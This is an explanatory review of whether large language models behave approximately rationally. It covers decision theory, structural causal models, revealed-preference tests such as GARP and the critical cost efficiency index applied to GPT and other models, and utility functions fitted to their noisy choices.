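# Are large language models approximately rational, and can a causal model describe their behaviour?

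## What it means for a language model to be approximately rational

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train most of these models further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, and the resulting models are used in chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of these systems now also browse the web, write and run code and carry out long projects. People who watch them tend to explain their behaviour as they would a person's, saying, for example, that the assistant booked the wrong flight because it thought the meeting was on Tuesday, or because it was trying to save money.

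Decision theory, the study of choice in economics and philosophy, calls an agent rational if its choices fit together as those of something with stable preferences, beliefs and goals would. Experiments can test whether LLMs come close to this, and on how many kinds of task. There is also a theoretical question. If an LLM's behaviour is orderly enough, can a causal model (a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others) describe it, and what could an observer then predict? *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) cites two relevant theorems. Halpern and Piermont show that a causal world model can formally describe an AI's behaviour to the extent that the behaviour satisfies certain axioms of rationality. Richens and Everitt reach the same conclusion for systems that can solve tasks in many environments. Both theorems assume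 that behaviour meets certain conditions, and only experiments can tell whether an LLM's does.

### Three standards of rationality

Writers on LLMs use "rational" in at least three senses and often conflate them. The first is having consistent preferences. For example, an agent that picks tea over coffee and coffee over water should not pick water over tea. An agent can meet this standard whatever it prefers, and even if its beliefs are false. The second is making decisions that fit one's own beliefs, even when those beliefs are mistaken. The third is pursuing a given goal effectively. This standard is based on results, so mistakes about the facts count against the agent.

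A language model can have consistent preferences and still make decisions that do not fit its stated beliefs or achieve its goal. Suppose that a user tells a model to win as many points as it can from a series of bets. The model gives an event a probability of 60 per cent, then turns down a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one point if it does not. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, suggest that this pattern may be a sign of incoherence. Accepting the bet would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, while refusing gains nothing. If the model turns down every bet of this kind, its preferences are consistent, since it always ranks refusing above accepting. However, its decisions do not fit the probability it stated, and its final score of zero is a poor result given its instructions.

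The refusals could still be rational if the model is so averse to losing that the loss of one point weighs more than one and a half times as much as the gain of two. The refusals alone don't rule this out. This is a general problem with inferring beliefs from behaviour, because an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can often explain the same act by either an odd belief or an odd desire. Some of Smolin and Wilder's prompts specify the payoffs, but this helps only to the extent that the model adopts them.

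An example from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, shows another way to meet some of these standards and fail one. A drone is meant to deliver a pizza, but its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone's preferences may be perfectly consistent, and its flight fits its map, but it fails to achieve its goal.

### Preferences, utility and expected utility

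A *preference relation* is a ranking of options, which an observer reads off from which option an agent chooses over which. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Most real options are gambles of some sort. Decision theorists therefore rank lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the *expected utility* of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery L that gives outcome ω with probability L(ω),

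EU(L) = Σ L(ω) · u(ω), summed over all outcomes ω.

The classical reason to take this formula seriously is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine restates. The theorem assumes four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles such as the one with tea, coffee and water. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If a preference relation satisfies all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

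An agent's utilities can be derived from its choices. We assign the best of three outcomes utility 1 and the worst utility 0, then find the lottery between them that the agent considers exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. If that lottery yields the best outcome with probability 0.7, the middle outcome has utility 0.7. Only the scale is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change any choice. The probabilities in the lotteries are given, so an agent can pass this test without holding any beliefs of its own about how likely things are. This is one more reason to keep consistency separate from the fit between decisions and beliefs.

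Levine argues from selection that a machine might satisfy such axioms. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a little for each trade around the cycle and end up where it started, but poorer, so competition may eliminate such agents. Training pushes in a similar direction, because reinforcement learning sets an explicit objective by scoring a system's actions with a numerical reward. But Levine also warns that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its effective utility, especially when it is used in conditions unlike those of its training. The arguments from selection and training are therefore reasons to look for utility-maximizing behaviour in LLMs, but they do not show that LLMs behave this way.

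### How near, and over what range

No real system can be exactly rational. Levine attributes this to the computation required, since a perfect maximizer would have to revise all its probabilities by Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and then search an exponentially large space of possible futures. The realistic claim is that LLMs are *approximately* rational, which is meaningful only if we specify how far they are from exact rationality. For preferences, we can count the choices that contradict the best-fitting ranking, or calculate how much money the inconsistencies would cost. For beliefs, we can measure how well a single probability accounts for all of a model's answers about the same case.

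Such a score also needs a baseline, because short tests are easy to pass by luck. Someone who flips a coin to choose between each pair of three drinks can produce eight patterns of choice. Two of the eight are cycles, so random choices pass the test of transitivity three times out of four.

*Regret* is a natural measure of how far an agent is from being rational in pursuing a goal. It is the gap between the agent's result and the best achievable result in the same environment, where an environment is a decision problem with its variables, the mechanisms that link them, the available actions and a definition of success. A system may have large regret because it lacks the ability to do better or because it does not use its ability towards the goal, and the size of the regret alone cannot distinguish these causes.

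Regret in a single environment can mislead, as Levine's thermostat example shows. In an ordinary house, a thermostat keeps the room near the set temperature. If someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of the heater, a fall in temperature turns on the cooling, which makes the room colder still. A claim that a system succeeds over a "wide range" of tasks therefore needs a list of the environments in that range, or at least a rule for deciding which ones belong. The Richens–Everitt theorem, as Levine presents it, uses such a rule, which starts with a decision problem and alters it through a family of local changes. Each change either replaces a variable with a chosen function of its old value, for example by fixing it at a constant or flipping it, or hides some of what the agent could observe. The agent learns which change is in force, and for each change one compares its policy (its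 rule for choosing actions) with the best policy for the altered problem.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* (SCM) makes precise the idea of altering one mechanism and leaving the rest alone. Bellot and colleagues take their definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM consists of observed variables, unobserved outside factors, a probability distribution over those factors, and an equation for each observed variable that determines its value from some of the other observed variables and its own outside factors. No variable may depend on itself, either directly or through other variables.

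We can model a kitchen with three variables, fire (F), smoke (S) and alarm (A), each of which is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). There is a fire on 10 per cent of days and, independently, somebody burns the toast on 10 per cent of days. Either one causes smoke. The alarm sounds if there is smoke, unless the battery is flat, which it is 5 per cent of the time. In equations, F = U₁, S = F or U₂, and A = S and not U₃, where the U's are outside factors that determine whether a fire starts (U₁), the toast burns (U₂) and the battery is flat (U₃).

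An *intervention*, written do(S = 1), sets smoke to 1 by deleting the equation that normally determines smoke and putting the constant in its place. A smoke machine does exactly that. The other two equations stay as they were. Seeing smoke and making smoke then have quite different consequences:

| What happens | Probability of fire | Probability that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen or done | 10% | 18% |
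| A person sees smoke | 53% | 95% |
| A smoke machine makes smoke | 10% | 95% |
| A person sees that there is no smoke | 0% | 0% |
| A fan removes all smoke | 10% | 0% |

Smoke occurs on 19 per cent of days, and fire accounts for 10 of those 19 points, so the chance of fire given smoke is 53 per cent. The smoke machine leaves the chance of fire at 10 per cent because it breaks the link from fire to smoke, while the link from smoke to alarm still works. The last two rows matter most for deciding what to do. Somebody who knew only that kitchens without smoke never burn might buy a fan to prevent fires, but the fan would only stop the alarm from sounding, and there would be just as many fires.

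Environments can also differ less drastically. Bellot and colleagues say there is a shift on a variable when its equation, or the distribution of its outside factors, differs between two environments. Suppose a careless cook moves in, so that toast now burns on half of all days. The probability of fire given smoke is then only 18 per cent. Suppose also that leaving the building means a loss of 3 units and staying during a fire means a loss of 10. In the old kitchen, the best rule was to leave whenever there was smoke, because the expected loss from staying was 5.3. In the new one, that expected loss is 1.8, so an agent that keeps leaving has a regret of about 1.2 each time smoke appears. If the agent still believes burnt toast is rare, its preferences are coherent and its decisions fit its beliefs, and the regret comes entirely from its outdated model of the kitchen.

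### Whose causal model?

The phrase "causal model" has two uses in this field. It can mean the agent's *world model*, a representation of how the environment works that the agent has or that an observer merely attributes to it. It can also mean an outside observer's model of the whole system, including the agent. In the kitchen, the agent's world model covers fire, smoke and alarm. An observer's model contains those and adds the agent's decision to stay or leave, with an equation for what determines it. For an LLM, this equation may need surprising inputs. If rewording the prompt changes the answer while the facts in the prompt stay the same, the observer must draw an arrow from wording to decision that has no counterpart in the agent's world model.

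Bellot and colleagues use SCMs to represent both the AI's internal model and the real environment, and stress that there is no reason in principle to expect the two to match. They define a belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from the internal model, such as that a certain decision has an 80 per cent probability of leading to a certain outcome. Evidence for one of these models is not evidence for the other. For example, an engineer can write a complete causal model of a house with a thermostat in it, even though the thermostat has no meaningful world model.

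Saying that an agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs and preferences is a weaker claim than saying that it uses them internally to make decisions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent with orderly preferences behaves *as if* it maximized expected utility, whether or not it performs that calculation. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues require their structural causal model (SCM) of an AI's decision-making to track its behaviour, but they make no claim about its actual cognitive architecture. In their example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold causes food to be scarce, and this description helps predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

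Claims about mechanism need evidence from inside the system, which no record of choices can replace, however consistent. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists what an internal representation would have to do to count as a belief: it should be accurate where one would expect true beliefs, cohere with the system's other representations, appear across different domains, and typically help to generate the output. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss at length an experiment by Li and colleagues that provides evidence from inside a model. Li's group trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes erred on only 1.7 per cent of squares, which is good evidence that the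 network carries information about the board. Testing whether the network uses that information to choose its moves requires altering the internal activity and observing the output.

### Does successful prediction establish belief?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of as-if description. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how to predict a chess computer's moves. One can work from its circuits and the laws of nature (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming that nothing breaks (the design stance). Neither is practical for an opponent at the board, who does better to work out the most rational move, given the goals of the game and the machine's information. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the method. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it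 ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the evidence requires.

In 1971 Dennett said that his definition did not imply that such systems really have beliefs. Ten years later he held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. This is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that they predict or explain well enough, assuming rationality. An obvious objection is that this view counts too many things as believers. A lectern, for example, behaves just as a rational agent would if it wanted above all to stay where it is. Dennett answers that attributing this desire to the lectern adds no predictive power, because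 we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the desire to fit. Likewise, beliefs and preferences that an observer has fitted to an LLM's past answers are worth attributing to it when they predict answers the observer has not yet seen.

Opponents reply that even accurate prediction is the wrong kind of evidence. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour but differ in the information processing that determines whether that behaviour is intelligent. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but lacks intelligence. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the argument and attributes the machine's shortcoming to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

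Researchers also disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs and desires. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) treats much everyday talk of this sort as harmless shorthand, as when people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park but don't try to reason with it. It leaves open that such terms might one day be literally true of a system built on an LLM. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, point to cases in which LLMs use new names for new things, and note that beliefs, desires and intentions would explain them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls those who attribute mental states to LLMs inflationists and their opponents deflationists, and examines a common deflationist argument, that the humanlike behaviour of LLMs is not robust. Goldstein and Levinstein take a middle position. They find strong evidence that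 LLMs represent the world internally, but inconclusive evidence for the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire also require.

Some researchers avoid the dispute. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether interpretationism is right about the nature of belief and ask only whether attributing beliefs helps to predict what a model will do. An experimenter can answer that question. A deflationist can accept a positive answer as a fact about behaviour, while an interpretationist will take it as evidence of belief.

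## Consistency of choices under changing prices and budgets

A shopper who buys more tea than coffee may like tea better, or tea may have been cheaper that week. Economists separate the two explanations by changing the prices and watching what the shopper buys. This method, called *revealed preference*, dates to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. From each choice, an observer infers that the chooser liked the selected bundle at least as well as anything else the same money could have bought. The method doesn't require reports about beliefs or feelings, and economists have used it on children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. It can also be used on an LLM that can state how it would divide a budget.

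### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a chooser has 10 units of money to spend on two goods, A and B, and always wants more of both. When A costs 2 and B costs 1, it buys 4 of A and 2 of B, written (4, 2), for 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. When the prices are swapped, it buys (2, 4), which also costs 10. Each bundle would have cost only 8 at the prices where the chooser bought the other. So in the first case it could have bought (2, 4) and spent the remaining 2 on two more of B. It chose (4, 2) over that larger bundle, (2, 6), which it likes better than (2, 4), so it must prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that it prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2).

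The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids such contradictions. A bundle x is directly revealed preferred to y if the chooser bought x when y cost no more. Revealed preference also carries through chains, so if x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, then x did not cost strictly less than y when the chooser bought y. The condition allows equal costs because somebody who finds two equally expensive bundles equally good may buy either.

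A second chooser buys (2, 6) at prices (2, 1) and (6, 2) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs 10, but the other bundle would have cost 14 each time. Neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles, so GARP holds. This chooser buys more of the cheaper good each time, while the first chooser buys more of the more expensive one.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that satisfying GARP amounts to more than avoiding contradictions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem as an equivalence. A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the goods, for which every purchase was the best one affordable. Both conditions hold exactly when one can find a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that

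uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ · pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here xₜ is the bundle bought at prices pₜ, uₜ is its utility, and λₜ is the value of an extra unit of money at purchase t. The term pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at prices pₜ. For the first chooser, this is 8 − 10 = −2 whichever purchase is t, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. For the second chooser, it is 14 − 10 = 4 whichever purchase is t, so setting both utilities to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the condition.

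We can construct a utility function for the second chooser from these numbers by scoring each bundle as the smaller of 2A + B and A + 2B. At prices (2, 1), no bundle costing 10 can score more than 10, and (2, 6) scores exactly 10. At the other prices, (6, 2) also reaches the maximum score of 10. Many other functions would fit these two purchases equally well, which Andrews notes is generally true of finite sets of choices.

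### Measuring how far choices fall short

A single contradiction is enough to fail GARP, so researchers usually also report the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which Afriat also introduced. To calculate it, we count x as revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost no more than a fraction e of the money spent on x. Lowering e from 1 discards the comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. The CCEI is the largest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP. In the first example, each rejected bundle would have cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction lasts until e falls to 0.8, which is the CCEI. Researchers often interpret this to mean that the chooser wasted up to a fifth of its money.

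The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose somebody buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) for 10, and later buys (2, 6) at prices (1, 2) for 14. At the first prices (2, 6) also cost 10, and at the second (4, 2) would have cost only 8. GARP fails, but any e below 1 removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions, each choice depends only on its own prices and income, and the chooser spends the whole budget. The money pump index avoids the problem because it is positive exactly when GARP fails. It measures how much an adversary could extract by trading against the inconsistencies.

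### The first budget experiments on GPT

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave these problems to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model made 25 choices, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The pair of goods depended on the domain: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the decision maker and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. Each of the four domains had 100 runs. For comparison, 347 people from a representative US sample did the same kinds of task.

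Depending on the domain, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs had no GARP violation at all. The average CCEI was higher than that of the human subjects in every domain, as the first two columns show:

| Domain | People | GPT-3.5, standard format | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choice from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
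| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The last two columns show how much this result depended on presentation. The standard prompt gave prices as the number of units that one point buys. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points that one unit costs, the budgets stayed the same but consistency fell in all four domains. It also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 bundles. People's consistency fell under both changes too, at least in the risk and time tasks, but by a smaller amount. Telling the model to act as a woman, an elderly person or a college graduate made no significant difference, and neither did raising the temperature, which makes its output more random.

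Chen and colleagues speculate that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the wording was unfamiliar. This cannot fully explain the lower scores, because always spending half the points on each good maximizes the product A × B and therefore satisfies GARP perfectly. The scores would fall only if the model split the points equally in some problems and not in others.

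### Later models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks on two large models and two small ones. In the standard format the model answered one budget problem at a time, with the earlier part of the conversation still in view. Two variations put all 25 problems into one prompt or replaced free allocation with a list of 21 options. Each cell gives the average CCEI for risk, then for the social task:

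| Model | Standard format | All 25 in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

GPT-4o did not have the difficulty with listed options that GPT-3.5 had, but the small models still did. Average consistency scores in comparable human experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices, so the two large models scored above the human range in both. But their scores are at the top of the scale, where the test can't measure differences in how well they choose. The standard format also included each model's earlier answers, so some of the consistency may come from copying them.

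All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Andrews's August 2026 review cites GARP tests only of still older language models, so the near-perfect scores may not hold for current systems, particularly when they work as agents on long tasks. The closest newer evidence comes from portfolio choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses six revealed-preference diagnostics, including transitivity and monotonicity, instead of a GARP test on budgets. The models' choices imply the textbook pattern in which an investor accepts more risk only for a higher expected return. But the paper distinguishes this coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features.

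### Does an expert role make a model less consistent?

One much-cited result suggests that role prompts can make a model's choices much less consistent. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) used standing instructions to make OpenAI's o1-mini act as an economist or a biotechnology expert, then gave it budget problems modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. The average CCEI was 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert, compared with 0.916 for an agent without a specialist role. Wen concludes that specialization conflicts with economic rationality.

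There are several reasons to doubt this. The agent without a specialist role also violated GARP in 99 of 100 runs, so the role cannot have introduced the violations. The biotechnologist had 88 violations. If these are also counts of runs, and the other 12 runs had a CCEI of 1, then the 88 had an average CCEI below 0.01. Removing the contradictions would then require ignoring nearly every comparison among the choices. A fault in recording or scoring the answers seems at least as likely as choices this inconsistent. Wen's figures for GPT, attributed to Chen and colleagues, have a similar problem. They show 3 violations and an average CCEI of 0.873, but 97 perfect runs out of 100 would bring the average to at least 0.97.

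Wang and colleagues ran a broader test, comparing 14 personas with the standard prompt for four models and two domains. The personas included occupations, with descriptions of each job's tasks. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in CCEI. However, personas often changed what the same models chose in games about sharing money and taking risks. A role can therefore alter a model's preferences while leaving its choices within that role consistent, so Andrews recommends holding the role fixed throughout each set of problems. Wang and colleagues did not test o1-mini, so an effect specific to that model remains possible.

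### Prices on moral opinions

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) extended the method to moral judgements. Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five moral statements from 0 to 5. Two of the statements were that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm, and that using personal data without consent is acceptable if society benefits significantly. After one unconstrained round, the models answered under 160 different constraints, each time picking one of 100 sets of ratings that met the constraint. In one round, for example, twice the first rating plus the other four had to add up to 12, so raising the first rating by one point meant lowering the others by two points in total. Other rounds changed which rating had the greater weight, or measured some ratings from the opposite end of the scale.

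Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Only seven of the 39 models beat at least 95 per cent of their simulated choosers, and two of the seven, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, beat 99 per cent. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have reached the 95 per cent mark by luck, so some of the seven were really consistent, though one or two may have done so by chance. Several models always chose "Option 1", which amounts to choosing at random because the lists were in random order.

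Even the successful models did not satisfy GARP exactly, and the lowest CCEI among the seven was 0.333. Seror cautions that such scores probably understate consistency, because the 100 options may have left out a model's most preferred answer. Seror's fitted utility functions put the seven models' ideal ratings between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. This could reflect a settled moral outlook or a habit of picking moderate answers. One of the seven, the small model Llama 3.2 1B, rated every statement 0 in the free round, although the function fitted to its other choices put its ideals between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have censored itself in the free round. Another possible explanation is that the fitted preferences predict badly outside the constrained rounds.

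### What a high score rules out

Random choosers often pass a test with few budgets. In the two-budget example, suppose the chooser picks a random point on each budget line. The choices conflict only if the first bundle contains more than 3⅓ of A and the second contains more than 3⅓ of B. Each has a one in three chance, so both happen one time in nine, and a random chooser passes the other eight. Economists say that such a test has low *power*. With 25 budgets, there are 300 pairs of choices that could conflict. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, 99.9 per cent of random choosers violated GARP with that many budgets, so luck does not explain the high scores of GPT-3.5 and its successors.

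The model's consistent choices could still come from a fixed rule. A chooser that always buys equal amounts of A and B maximizes the smaller of the two amounts, and one that spends everything on A maximizes the amount of A. Both get a CCEI of 1 however many budgets they face, and neither rule requires knowing what the goods are. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by checking whether the model bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. The average rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity was between −0.951 and −0.992 for GPT-3.5, compared with −0.673 to −0.826 for people. This rules out buying equal amounts, which would keep the proportions fixed whatever the prices. But it does not rule out spending equally on each good, because a chooser following that rule buys half as much of a good when its price doubles.

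The fitted utility functions suggest that GPT-3.5 may have followed another simple rule, copying the ratio of the numbers in the prompt. The weight on the first good was between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four domains, and the curvature of the function was between 0.46 and 0.52. The human estimates varied far more, with a weight of 0.735 for one's own money against a stranger's but 0.513 for money today against money in a month. If weight and curvature are both exactly one half, utility is highest when the points are divided in proportion to the exchange rates. For example, when a point buys 3 units of A or 1 of B, 75 points go to A and 25 to B. A model that merely copied the ratio would therefore produce nearly the same estimates in every domain. Copying might also help to explain why choices became so much less consistent when the prices were reworded, since a model that copied the new ratio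 would put more points on the more expensive good. The estimates do not prove that GPT-3.5 worked this way, because a person who valued the goods according to this function would make the same choices.

Even a procedure that maximizes nothing can produce choices that satisfy GARP. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) generates artificial consumers by drawing a random bundle for each budget and keeping it only if it and the bundles already kept satisfy GARP. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function therefore describes each consumer's purchases perfectly.

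As Andrews emphasizes, GARP captures everything that utility maximization implies for a set of budget choices, so if the choices pass, only new data could reject utility maximization. Most budget experiments on LLMs use only two goods, where checking pairs of choices is equivalent to checking longer chains. Andrews accepts that the test by Chen and colleagues was powerful enough for its purpose, but expects GARP to be more demanding with more goods and more budgets. Human results suggest the same. In an experiment with three assets and 50 budgets that Aguiar and Kashaev reanalyse, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870. The people and tasks were different from those in Chen and colleagues' study, so the number of goods may only partly explain the low pass rate.

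Beliefs also play no part in GARP. Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay out, but a unit in the first costs twice as much as a unit in the second. Somebody who puts all 10 points into the first account gets a 50 per cent chance of 5 units, although the second offered the same chance of 10 units. Always choosing the first account satisfies GARP because it maximizes the amount in that account, but it makes no sense for anybody who knows the odds and wants money. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a stricter axiom, which requires a single set of probabilities and a single concave utility function for money to explain all the choices. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no tests of this kind on LLMs.

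### Training a model to pass

Andrews proposes using these axioms in training as well as testing. A developer would generate budget problems, calculate the CCEI of the model's answers, and penalize the model by 1 − CCEI. No human would need to judge which answers are right. The problems could range from groceries to retirement savings. Each could be worded in several ways, with the model also penalized for contradictions between wordings. A second model could search for problems likely to expose violations. Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways and that somebody must decide how heavily to weight it. They also cite evidence that the CCEI is highly sensitive to experimental design.

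They prefer to train on consistent data, and have tried this on Chronos-2, Amazon's time-series forecasting model. After training on their artificial consumers, its errors in predicting real people's purchases fell by 31 per cent for the next period and by 17 to 18 per cent over horizons of 5 to 15 periods. This shows that GARP carries useful information about human demand. The experiment did not test whether such training would make an LLM's own choices more consistent, because Chronos-2 only forecast other people's choices.

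If a model's choices pass GARP, Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits them, whether or not the model was trained to pass. But training makes a pass weaker evidence that the model's choices are orderly elsewhere. GPT-3.5 passed without any training aimed at GARP, which was at least a hint that its other choices might be orderly too. After training on the penalty, a model would be expected to score high on similar problems even if it had learned only a trick for budget questions. The penalty does not discourage such tricks, since buying equal amounts every time brings it to zero. Andrews makes the related point that a perfectly coherent model may have terrible goals, and therefore wants the penalty to supplement other training signals.

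Testing whether a trained model chooses consistently would require problems unlike those it trained on, with more goods, unfamiliar wording and choices that affect the task at hand. Researchers could also fit a utility function to half of the model's choices and see how well the function predicts the rest. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) found no study that had yet run tests of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) on models trained with objectives built around such axioms.

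## Utility functions fitted to noisy choices

A budget test treats each answer as a definite choice. But an LLM gives every possible answer a probability, and the software that runs it usually draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. Somebody who asks a model ten times whether it prefers tea or coffee may get tea eight times and coffee twice. A test that allows no contradictions would fail the model, but the split suggests that it ranks tea only somewhat above coffee. Researchers can fit utilities to such frequencies to estimate how strongly a model prefers one option to another, even for outcomes that have no price.

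### Random utility models

In a *random utility model*, the chooser picks the option with the higher utility more often, but not always. Each option has an average utility, random noise raises or lowers it at every choice, and the chooser takes whichever option comes out higher. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the noise follows a normal distribution. If option x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and likewise for y, then

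P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5. The fraction is then 1/1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the chooser picks x 84 per cent of the time. With variances of 2 instead, the fraction is 1/2 and the figure drops to 69 per cent.

LLMs already contain a formula of this kind. At each step the network computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

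P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ), summed over all tokens j,

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature. Suppose a prompt asks for "A" or "B", the logit of "A" is higher by 1, and all other tokens are negligible. The model then answers "A" 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, and 88 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that the softmax yields exactly the probabilities of a random utility model in which the logits are the average utilities and the noise follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution. Economists have used the same formula to model consumer choice since Daniel McFadden's work in 1972. They have to estimate people's utilities from choices, but anyone with access to an LLM's weights can read the logits directly.

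This equivalence doesn't show that a model has preferences, because any logits, even those of an untrained network, rank the labels within one prompt. The claim that a model has preferences becomes testable only when the same option appears in many prompts against different alternatives, and a single utility for that option has to account for all the answers.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt showed two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models. In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they combined the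 answers from both orders of the options.

Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about only some of the pairs. They began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian mean and variance for each outcome. They then added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the utilities, and repeated the process. Finally, they checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the model's more frequent answer on pairs left out of the fitting.

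This accuracy rose steadily with model scale. So did the models' average confidence, meaning how far their answers were from an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues use as a rough measure of completeness. Confidence is weak evidence on its own, since the models had to answer every question and a model following an arbitrary rule could also answer confidently. The transitivity results are stronger evidence. Among random sets of three outcomes, the chance of a cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by coin flip. The wide range of outcomes probably helped, since few models would misrank one as extreme as the asteroid.

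Probes like those in the Othello experiment could also predict an outcome's fitted utility from the network's internal activity. In the largest models, the utilities predicted by the probes matched the choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to them. As in that experiment, the probes' success does not show that the network uses this information to choose.

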